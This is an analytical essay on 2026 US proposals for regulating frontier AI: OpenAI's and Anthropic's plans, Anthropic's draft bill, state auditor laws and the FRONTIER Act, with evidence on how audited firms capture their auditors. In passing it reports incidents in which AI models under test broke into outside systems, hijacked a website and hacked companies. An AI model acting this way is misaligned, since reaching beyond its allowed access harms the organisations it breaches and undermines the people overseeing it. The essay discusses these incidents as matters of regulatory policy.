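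The waiting rule also changes who suffers when CAISI is short of staff. In the example with eight models, five would wait a combined 210 days longer than under OpenAI's rule with a 30-day limit. That would give labs a strong reason to lobby for a larger CAISI budget. Under OpenAI's rule, labs wait no more than 30 days, and the public bears the risk of the five untested models.

CAISI could cope with a 30-day limit by evaluating only the three models that looked most dangerous, if the law let it choose the order. It could also evaluate all eight briefly. Three teams working for 30 days have 90 team-days, which allows about 11 days per model instead of 30. Every model would then count as evaluated, but CAISI might miss a good deal.

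OpenAI did not say whether CAISI should finish an evaluation that runs past the deadline. A late result would still be useful if the lab could withdraw the model, but not if the public had already downloaded its weights.

### The Institute for Security and Technology's critique

Khan set aside OpenAI's motives and looked at what Congress would have to build to make the blueprint work, much of which does not exist yet. The evaluations, the audits and the restriction on government use all need test methods, and the audits also need qualified assessors. Creating these would take years, whereas Congress could displace the state laws with a single vote. If it did that first, Khan warned, the state rules would disappear before federal ones could replace them. OpenAI had partly anticipated this, since it wanted duties phased in and preemption only alongside a comprehensive federal framework. But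 Congress could easily preempt the state laws and leave the work of building the federal system for later.

The blueprint does not define some of its most important terms. OpenAI did not define "severe risk", although the evaluations, whistleblower protections and liability rules all depend on some version of it. The company also did not say how capable a model must be before it needs an evaluation. Khan expects a long argument over what counts as a "critical safety incident". In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents, and four years later the government had still not settled which incidents companies must report.

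The hardest term to define is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of AI. OpenAI called it potentially the most consequential safety issue of the coming decade and acknowledged that policymakers had no reliable way to measure it. CAISI would develop the measures with the labs and others, partly from data the labs supplied. Khan sees this as the most lasting source of industry influence in the plan, because whoever defines the measure also defines what counts as dangerous. American bicycle makers gained influence in the same way when they drafted their own safety standards. Khan proposes letting the labs contribute, but publishing the methods, having independent experts check them and leaving the final wording to CAISI.

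On capacity, Khan objects to "a mandate whose failure mode is automatic permission". Khan thinks running the tests is fairly cheap and most of the money would have to go on scarce experts and classified computers. With about five frontier labs to cover, government staff might be able to do all the assessments without waiting for a private industry of assessors to grow. Khan would either match CAISI's funding to its workload or replace automatic release with a time-limited extension. An extension would reduce the problem, but in the example above, one 30-day extension would still leave two models without an evaluation.

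Khan accepts that publicity and the threat of lawsuits could work for most risks. They work least well against catastrophes, and this was also the main weakness of Anthropic's 2024 proposal for California.

### Testing without a licence

A veto would also have drawbacks, because an agency could use it out of excessive caution or to favour another company. Khan recognises that OpenAI's design avoids "a single government censor" between a company and its release, and calls this a legitimate liberal value.

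Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the blueprint seemed reasonable. Ball argued that tests by a civilian agency, mostly without classified material, would not turn into a licensing system, whereas the classified process in Trump's order might. The order disclaims any authority to impose licensing, preclearance or permits, according to Alston & Bird's *New executive order promotes AI innovation while strengthening cybersecurity defenses*. But if a lab could not see how the government had reached a bad result, it would find the result hard to dispute and might feel that it had to hold the model back.

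The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Ball in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, thought that an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block a release by itself was hard to object to and might even help the labs. But if the results were "flashing red", Mowshowitz wrote, security officials and the president would step in with or without specific authority, and the labs would cooperate.

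If Mowshowitz is right, the government would have an informal veto under OpenAI's plan, but that is a weak defence of the design. An informal veto lacks the written grounds, deadline and right of appeal that can come with a formal one and protect the lab. The public could not rely on it either, because it would depend on who was president and how that person felt about the company.

### The request of September 2026

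On 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory AI safety rules before it adjourned. The request followed several incidents in which models from OpenAI and other developers gained access to outside systems during testing, according to Shah (2026), in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI's agents had also hijacked a German website in the spring, and company officials had known about the hijacking for weeks without disclosing it.

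Lehane mostly referred readers to the June blueprint for the design of the federal framework, but added a duty for developers to monitor their models for misalignment, meaning behaviour that violates human intentions or established limits, and to show that their safeguards worked. Developers would also have to promptly notify in writing any organisation whose security their model had bypassed without permission during development or testing, if the model had gained material access to protected systems or confidential information. In June OpenAI had asked for incident reports only about deployed models, so its own summer incidents might have fallen outside that rule. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (2026) observed that OpenAI wanted a legal obligation to report the sort of problem it had just had. OpenAI would have had little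 reason to ask for this if it only wanted a weak regulator.

The Next Web also reported that OpenAI wanted Congress to require "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment", but Lehane had not asked for that. The only such gate in the statement was OpenAI's own, which it had introduced for its new model, Astra, before wider use inside the company. OpenAI ran this check, which could hold a model back, and decided what counted as passing. Under OpenAI's plans as of September, the government evaluation in the June blueprint would come later, before public release, and could not block the release.

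Lehane wrote that governments should establish "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". This is hard to reconcile with the June blueprint. Unless some public body had the power to order a lab to stop, each lab would still decide for itself, and OpenAI did not say which body should have that power.

OpenAI would continue to support state laws until Congress acted. It endorsed four California bills, including some it had previously declined to endorse, and said a recent jump in AI capabilities had led it to reconsider. Six days later, Lehane told lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would require independent audits of the largest AI companies' models. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* described this as the first time the company had backed such a federal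 mandate. OpenAI had asked for independent assessments in June, but now it was supporting a bill in Congress.

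## Anthropic's 2026 proposal: an agency that can block a release within limits

On 10 June 2026, eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic published a plan that could give the government power to stop a lab from releasing a model. Its chief executive, Amodei, explained the reasoning the same day in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposed regulating AI the way agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulate aircraft, and wrote that a frontier model's release "should be blocked or reversed" if the model fell short of high safety standards. Axios wrote in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

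The rules proposed in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would apply to a handful of the largest labs, including Anthropic, and would cover biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make any of these worse. A lab would publish a safety framework, a system card (an account of a model's abilities and risks) with each major release, and a report on its overall risks at least every six months. An outside evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the lab's most capable models and publish a review.

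### Aircraft and cars

Amodei compared AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, but the United States regulates these in different ways. Airlines cannot fly passengers in a new type of airliner until the FAA has approved its design, and drugs also need approval before sale. Carmakers certify that their own new cars meet federal safety standards, and then sell them. The government can order a recall later, but may have to go to court if the carmaker refuses.

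Anthropic's framework is closer to the system for cars, because a lab would not need permission to release a model. The evaluator would review the lab "regularly", but the framework does not require a review to finish before each release. A new model could therefore be in public use for months before an outsider assessed it. This may be a drafting oversight, since Amodei's essay mentions testing before release. OpenAI's plan is stricter, because CAISI would normally test a model before the public could use it.

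The FAA can also act on its own reading of the evidence. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, it grounded the aircraft by emergency order. Under some versions of Anthropic's plan, the AI agency could not take similar action.

### When the agency could act

The agency would read the system cards, risk reports and evaluators' reviews, and look for any of these violations:

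1. The lab has not completed and published the required documents or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified or not sufficiently independent.
3. The evaluator did not have enough time or access to do the work properly.
4. The lab's own risk assessment, or the outside evaluation, found that the lab's models "as deployed" pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with their safeguards.

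Only the last of these is about whether a model is dangerous. It also gives labs a reason to call a risk low, because a lab that honestly reported a significant risk would be admitting to a violation. Anthropic proposes to counter this with penalties for misleading statements, protection for whistleblowers, and the evaluator, who would say publicly whether the lab's evidence supported its conclusions.

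For any violation, the agency could seek fines for releasing models with inadequately controlled risks, or a ban on releasing further models until the lab fixed the problem. In extreme cases it could seek restrictions on models already in use. The ban on further releases is probably the most powerful of these penalties in practice, because labs compete by releasing new models every few months. Even a lab that had only skipped its evaluation could be barred from releasing its next model.

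Anthropic recommended some penalties regardless of what else legislators decided. The agency could seek fines from a lab that failed to run its evaluations, publish its safety framework or report serious incidents, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and with the lab's worldwide revenue. The proposal lists the power to block releases separately, under "possible approaches".

### Limits on the agency

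Anthropic also listed ways to stop the agency from misusing its power:

- *Acting only through a court.* The agency would have to sue for a remedy and could not impose one itself. If a catastrophe was imminent, a temporary remedy could take effect first and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it, or the court could hear the case quickly.
- *Acting only on the listed violations.* The agency could not seek a remedy because its own staff thought a model was dangerous. Officials could not invent a danger to punish a company they disliked, but they also could not act on a real danger that the lab and its evaluator had missed.
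- *Equal treatment.* The agency would have to hold models of equivalent capability to the same standards, and could not favour or punish a lab for unrelated reasons. A lab could then use a rival's treatment as evidence in court. With only a few labs to compare, and different safeguards on each model, it might struggle to find a close match.
- *Expedited review.* A lab could challenge a remedy through a fast court process. This matters most if the agency can impose remedies itself, because otherwise a judge is already involved.

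Anthropic said legislators could mix and match these options. One legislature could create an agency that orders a model off the market by itself and defends the order in court afterwards, while another could require a lawsuit for every remedy. Anthropic also suggested that governments could start with a lighter version and strengthen it as models became more capable and evaluators more experienced. It asked for a way to "block or deter" dangerous releases, so a law that deterred them only with fines would arguably be enough.

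Anthropic did not name the agency or say who would lead it or how the government would fund it, whereas OpenAI had at least chosen CAISI and asked Congress to pay for it. The vagueness is partly excusable, since Anthropic wanted states and other countries to be able to adapt the framework and admitted that it was surer of some parts than others. But it also makes the company's position unclear, because someone who wants an AI regulator like the FAA and someone who wants only fines could both claim Anthropic's support.

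### A disputed biological risk

Suppose legislators adopt all four safeguards. A lab releases a model and rates the remaining biological risk as low in its system card. At the next review, the evaluator's biologists get past the model's filters, conclude that the model gives amateurs substantial help in making a dangerous virus, and publish a finding of significant risk. The lab disputes this, saying the testers succeeded only because they had skills that amateurs lack.

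The agency cannot act on its own opinion about whether the evaluator's finding is right. The finding itself is the violation, so the agency only has to confirm that a qualified, independent evaluator made it. It can then sue to ban the lab's next release and limit the existing model. If the risk is imminent, temporary limits can begin immediately.

Anthropic did not specify what the judge would then decide. If the judge decides only whether the evaluator made the finding, the lab has almost no defence and the evaluator has in effect decided the case. If the judge decides whether the risk is real, the finding is just one piece of evidence, and the two sides' experts will argue about virology in front of someone who probably knows little about it. This choice would affect the balance of power more than most of the options Anthropic did list.

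| Step | Who decides | If the evaluator raised a false alarm | If the evaluator missed a real danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess the model | Evaluator | Finds a significant risk | Finds a low risk |
| Respond to the review | Lab | Can dispute it, add safeguards or withdraw the model | Has no reason to do anything |
| Bring a case | Agency | Can choose not to sue | Can sue only over the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access |
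| Impose temporary limits | Agency, until a court rules | Lab may lose sales in the meantime | Agency has no finding of risk to base them on |
| Order a final remedy | Court | Can reject the claim, if it may question the finding | Probably never hears a case about the danger |

A false alarm could be expensive for the lab, but the agency could drop the matter or the court might reject it. If a danger is missed, there are far fewer chances to correct the mistake. The agency's staff might have classified evidence that the model was dangerous and still have no violation to cite. If they were determined to find a fault in the evaluator's qualifications or access, they often could. But the agency would then be using a procedural complaint to act on its own view of the risk, which the safeguard was supposed to prevent.

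### Why Anthropic changed its position

In 2024 Anthropic asked California to drop its proposed agency and most enforcement before harm occurred, mainly because the science was immature. Amodei still thinks this was right at the time. In his essay he argued for caution in general because regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he wrote that a lab with a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95 percent of its compliance effort on items that barely mattered, and later discover serious risks that were not on the list. Laws are also much harder to revise than a company's policy.

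Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws first, including California's SB 53, and hoped that labs' disclosures would help legislators write better-targeted rules. Amodei went further in 2026 because "now the risks are clearly here". His main evidence was Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an Anthropic summary with the same title as the essay, reports that the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser.

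This answers about half of the 2024 objection, because Mythos showed that a frontier model can be dangerous but not that anyone can reliably measure the danger that remains after a lab adds safeguards. Anthropic conceded that a mature group of independent evaluators "does not yet exist". The evidence was also much stronger for cyberattacks than for biology, where Amodei wrote only that risks "may soon follow".

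Anthropic's view of regulators had changed less than its support for blocking might suggest. Its 2026 design can work with the inexperienced officials it had worried about, because evaluators make the technical judgements and judges can make the final decision. But Anthropic made an important concession on when the state could act before any harm occurred. In 2024 it would have allowed this only if a catastrophe was imminent, while under the 2026 design a "significant" risk could be enough.

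Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might soon resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aeroplanes, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures than the proposal contains. He did not want to write those rules yet, for the same reason he had not wanted the current ones in 2024.

### Internal models and missed dangers

A lab can use a dangerous model for its own research without selling it. Anthropic's proposal partly addresses this. Labs would have to report on internal models that were substantially riskier than their public ones, and evaluators would have access to a lab's most capable models. But a lab would need a system card only for a model it released for general access, and the finding of significant risk has to concern models "as deployed". If that means released to the public, the agency could learn about a dangerous internal model and have no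 power to stop its use. Anthropic's definition of catastrophic risk includes the development and storage of a model, but those words do not appear in its list of violations.

But a court might well decide that use by a lab's own staff counts as deployment, since Anthropic wrote elsewhere in the framework of models that a lab "deploys internally". The agency could also block the lab's next public release until the lab dealt with the internal model. That would be a serious threat to a lab that needed the sales, but less so to one that got most of a model's value from automating its own research.

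A model under test is harder to cover, because testing is not clearly a form of deployment. The Hugging Face intrusion involved an unreleased OpenAI prototype under test, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three companies during cybersecurity tests, after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic's proposed duty to report incidents might not have covered these cases either, because a loss of control on its own counts as an incident only if it kills or injures someone.

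The other main objection is that the agency could not act on its own judgement. Anthropic's answer is that officials free to use their own judgement might use it for political favouritism, and the limit is in any case optional. The framework also contains a possible way around the limit, because Anthropic wrote that a government agency would ideally be able to do the evaluations itself. If a government body such as CAISI evaluated a model and found a significant risk, another agency could sue on the basis of that finding without having to judge the model. If the same agency both evaluated models and sued, however, the limit would restrict it very little.

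### The draft bill of October 2026

Members of Congress were already writing their own bills. The FRONTIER Act reached the House in July, as did a bill that would require labs to be able to shut down their most powerful models. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators were negotiating a draft in September that included a power to block unsafe models. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

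Anthropic had also drafted a bill and was quietly showing it to lawmakers. Politico published the draft on 16 October. A spokesperson said it "represents the proposals outlined in" the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). However, the draft's power to block releases was considerably narrower than the framework's.

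| Question | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| Which agency? | Unnamed | Commerce Department |
| How great a risk? | Significant risk of catastrophic harm | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
| Can a missing or poor evaluation lead to a block? | Yes | No |
| Is the evaluator's finding enough to start a case? | Yes | No, Commerce must make its own case |
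| Who orders the block? | The agency or a court | A federal court |
| Can the agency set standards? | Possibly, with safeguards | Not for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model |

Under the draft, the case of the disputed virus would probably go differently. The evaluator would have to tell Commerce within 72 hours of finishing its assessment, but only if the risk was imminent. Commerce would then have to persuade a judge, who would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). Leaving every question to the judge favours the lab. Commerce could at least rely on its own view of the danger, which the strictest version of the June framework ruled out. But imminence is a difficult test for biological risks, because a model may help anyone who asks and the government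 may not know that somebody is planning an attack until very late. By requiring imminence, Anthropic largely returned to its 2024 position.

The draft angered safety advocates. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, pointed out that it would require the judge to consider how a block would harm the lab, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would presumably consider that harm anyway when deciding whether the risk was real, though the wording could still help a lab in a close case. Commerce would also be the only part of the government able to seek a block. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the draft would bar every other agency and official from suspending a model. Calvin thought this restriction and the limits on states would probably make a dangerous model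 harder to stop than under existing law.

Hashim thought Anthropic had written the draft to protect itself after the executive branch targeted it. He quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote that Anthropic "is more afraid that the government might enforce rules against Anthropic" than worried about whether the government could enforce them against everyone. Anthropic had reasons for that fear. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist after it refused some military uses of its models, Quartz reported, and the Commerce Department, which would enforce the draft bill, had temporarily imposed export controls on two of its models.

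Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that future proposals would deal with some of the other complaints, but he did not promise to change the test for blocking a model.

Either before this proposal or soon after it, Anthropic objected to a similar power in a planned Senate bill. Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing legislation on advanced AI, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, which relayed a report by Punchbowl. Anthropic opposed giving Commerce an ongoing power to seek injunctions, which are court orders to stop a company from doing something. It also pushed for a requirement that labs publicly disclose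 the risks of their systems. Anthropic would not have asked for the disclosures if it had wanted only a weak law, but it was more willing to publish its risks than to let Commerce act on them.

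## Private auditors certified by the state

Both June 2026 proposals relied on private organisations to examine the labs. The agency Anthropic proposed would act on an outside evaluator's findings, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to certify private assessors. Illinois and California passed laws on such organisations that summer, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced a federal bill.

In the basic design, the government certifies private evaluators to examine labs and can withdraw that certification. A private evaluator can pay more than a government office and hire faster. Several evaluators can try different methods, and a president cannot simply order them to clear a favoured company. Accountants already work under a similar system. American law requires public companies to hire private auditors, and a board created by Congress inspects the auditors' work. The main drawback is that the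 lab becomes the evaluator's customer.

### Broken promises and dangerous models

An outside examiner can check whether a lab keeps its promises, or whether its models are dangerous. Suppose a lab promises in its published framework to test how much each new model can help with work on pathogens, and to hold back any model that scores above 50. A compliance auditor checks whether the lab ran the test, recorded the result and followed its own limit. An accountant with some technical help could do much of this work. A technical assessor judges whether the test is any good, whether 50 is a sensible limit, and whether the model might be dangerous anyway. This requires virologists and people skilled at drawing out abilities that a model does not show at first.

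The two examinations can give opposite results. A lab with a dangerous model can pass a compliance audit if it promised very little, and a lab with a harmless model can fail because it skipped one of the monthly security drills it promised. If the law requires only a compliance audit, labs also have a reason to write vaguer frameworks, because vague promises are harder to break.

### Illinois SB 315

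Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as similar to the California and New York laws, except that large developers must also hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. The audits test whether a lab follows its own standards, according to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026). New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement in the RAISE Act, but it was removed during months of negotiation in which industry had a lot of influence.

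Illinois relies on qualifications written into the statute and does not license auditors. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that late amendments clarified those qualifications, what an audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, partly to answer concerns from Anthropic. The lab hires the auditor and must publish the framework, so outsiders can at least see what the auditor is checking.

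The law requires developers to comply with their own frameworks, so an auditor who finds that a lab broke its own rules has found evidence of a violation, but only the state attorney general can act on it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These are small sums for a frontier lab, which would probably worry more about the publicity. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits don't start until 2028.

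### California's SB 813 and AB 1405

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two bills on AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee called them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to decide how to select IVOs. The same agency would have written the auditing rules under SB 1047.

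Labs do not have to use an independent verification organization (IVO). A lab that does can choose its IVO and pay it market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on funding changes that affect its independence. It does not have to report its findings about particular labs, and bad findings have no automatic consequences. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is relevant but does not settle the case.

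An earlier version of the bill offered labs much more. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), it would have created a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, so a court would have assumed the developer was careful unless the injured person proved otherwise. That would have given labs a strong reason to seek certification and an equally strong reason to look for the easiest certifier. Legislators dropped the presumption, which reduced the incentive to look for an easy certifier but left labs with little reason to hire an IVO.

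AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct such an audit in California without joining a state registry. To register, an auditor must list its certifications and describe its procedures, but it does not have to pass a test. The state must also announce that registration is not an endorsement. The registry therefore works more like a business register than a certification scheme. The auditor gives its report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it. If an auditor breaks the rules, the state can remove it from the registry after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

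Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires a lab to undergo an audit. Legislators removed mandatory audits from SB 53 in 2025, so California has rules for auditors but does not require frontier labs to hire them.

### The FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Under the draft, CAISI's director would license IVOs. Large labs would have to retain one to inspect them twice a year and send its reports to the director (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The IVO would both check the lab's compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate.

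The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) grew out of that draft, and Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors. It assigns licensing to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and separates the compliance audit from the assessment of danger.

The compliance audit resembles the one in Illinois. It applies to frontier model developers that have earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Each year the lab hires a third party, which needs relevant expertise but no licence. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, although the lab may require the auditor to read them on the premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The House of Representatives'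 *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also requires the lab to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it redacts, so it cannot hide an embarrassing finding from the government by calling it a trade secret.

Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must undergo the assessment of danger. A lab that spent $20 billion but had almost no revenue would be exempt from both examinations. Labs that meet the thresholds must retain a licensed IVO, which reports at least every six months. The IVO sends each report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab cannot ask for changes before the government sees it. The IVO also looks at models that the lab uses only internally. OpenAI's blueprint left those models to periodic private reviews, and Anthropic's framework covered them only in part.

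The IVO has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but there is no agreed way to do this. An evaluator might have to weigh the value of a very good coding assistant against a small chance that it helps someone attack a power grid, and two honest evaluators could easily disagree. Each applicant for a licence proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. Outsiders also wrote the first drafts of standards for the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which often lacked the staff to check them.

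If a compliance auditor finds that a lab broke its framework, the US attorney general or participating state attorneys general can seek up to $1 million for each day of the violation. If an IVO finds weak safeguards, it recommends corrections, and the Under Secretary can write rules on when labs must make them. If an IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

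The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model without first persuading a judge, a step that Anthropic's October draft required. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A lab that disobeyed could face penalties of up to $10 million a day. The lab could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

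An IVO can also lose its licence if models it verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This rule is useful because it gives the IVO a reason to report every problem it finds, and perhaps some doubtful ones, even when its customer wants good news.

But the assessments could take a long time to start, because the duty begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an IVO that has room for a client. If the Under Secretary never licenses one, either because no applicant is good enough or through inaction, the duty never begins.

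The bill has not become law. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor, wanted a committee to take it up in September and add rules on containing models during testing (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). Eleven other AI bills or related measures were moving that summer, but none that had cleared committee had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

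| Law or bill | Who certifies the auditor | Who chooses and pays | What is disclosed | After a bad report | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the statute sets qualifications | Lab | Lab's framework is public | Attorney general can seek up to $1 million, then $3 million | Signed; audits from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | Lab, if it wants an assessment | IVO's methods and funding changes go to the state | Nothing automatic; the audit may matter in a lawsuit | Signed; selection rules due by 2028 |
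| California AB 1405 | Nobody; the state registers auditors | Audited company | Auditor's details are public; its report goes to the company | Nothing under this law | Signed; registration compulsory from 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Nobody; the bill sets qualifications | Lab | Summary and redacted report are public | Up to $1 million a day for violations | Not law |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Lab | Full report goes to the Under Secretary | Recommended corrections; emergency order if risk is imminent | Not law |

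### The labs' positions

OpenAI has supported outside audits in several states. It backed Illinois SB 315 and audits in a Massachusetts bill. On 9 September it endorsed four California bills, including two on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405; the other two concern children's chatbots and gene synthesis. OpenAI had not endorsed some of the four before, though Lehane did not say which. OpenAI gave up little by endorsing the auditor bills, since the state Senate had given SB 813 its final approval on 30 August by 37 votes to none, and Newsom signed both bills on the day OpenAI announced its support.

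OpenAI would still prefer technical assessments at the federal level, where it expects consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to sensitive information. This is reasonable, since an assessor of biological risks may need classified information that California cannot provide. CBS News reported that OpenAI supported the FRONTIER Act's third-party assessments six days later, which is consistent with this preference. OpenAI could support those assessments and still oppose the emergency orders, which conflict with its view in June that CAISI should not block releases.

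Anthropic and OpenAI did not join the technology lobby in fighting SB 315, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. But Anthropic has been wary of letting the state direct the auditors, both in its 2024 objections to SB 1047 and in its October 2026 draft bill. The FRONTIER Act would require the Commerce Department to set the kind of standards for evaluators that Anthropic's draft would have forbidden. Without such standards, the government would find it hard to reject a weak evaluator.

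The other labs' positions are less clear. Several technology trade associations opposed SB 813, but a trade association's position is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. Google, Meta and xAI have at least accepted external auditors of their own choosing by signing the White House accord.

### When the lab picks and pays

In all of these laws and bills, a lab chooses its own examiner and usually pays for the examination, so an evaluator might soften its findings to keep a client. With perhaps five frontier labs to examine, losing one could cost a specialist evaluator a fifth of its income. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved accounts from the energy company Enron that turned out to be badly misleading, even though the roughly $52 million it earned from Enron in 2000 was a tiny part of its total revenue.

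A lab that can shop around for an evaluator may get a dangerous model cleared even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has an 80 percent chance of noticing that a model is dangerous. A lab that must accept the first result has a 20 percent chance of getting the model cleared. If it can quietly consult three evaluators and submit the most favorable result, the chance that at least one misses the danger is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. With five evaluators, it is about 67 percent. Real evaluators would often miss the same things, so the increase would be smaller, but a lab that knew which evaluators were lenient would not need to consult several.

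A ban on fees that depend on the result does not remove the auditor's incentive to please the lab, because the lab can hire someone else next year. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward but argued that it lacked truly independent verification, and that oversight would begin too late without records made at the time.

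Letting labs choose their own evaluators has some advantages. A lab knows which evaluators understand its systems and can protect its secrets. It may also want a strict one, since a flaw found before release is far less harmful than a disaster afterwards. But the labs that most need a strict evaluator are probably the least likely to choose one.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

The best evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories with a high potential to pollute had to hire private auditors, approved by the state, to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change the system for some factories, and published the results in 2013.

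Researchers randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. In the control group, each factory still picked and paid its auditor. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

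Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories broke the limit for particulates, a type of air pollution. The repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the reported readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Auditors who worked in both groups reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

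Factories in the treatment group also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment for its environmental audits.

This is strong evidence that state approval does not keep auditors honest if the audited firm still picks and pays them. It is weaker evidence for any single remedy, because the researchers changed how auditors were assigned, paid and checked all at once. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring danger in an AI model. A second technician can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but a second AI evaluator may use different methods and honestly reach a different answer. Random checks would catch an evaluator that invented results, but they might not settle a dispute about a borderline model.

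### Possible cures

Disclosure is the easiest reform. The FRONTIER Act would require IVOs to report their funding sources, and a congressional watchdog would review their independence from the industry every year. But people who disclose a conflict may feel freer to act on it. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who earned more if the guess was too high. When the advisers had to disclose this, their average suggestion rose from about $20 to about $24, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough. A regulator should be harder to mislead than a volunteer. It would learn most from a list of every evaluator a lab had consulted, including those it dropped, which neither California law requires and which would reveal the kind of shopping around described in the earlier example.

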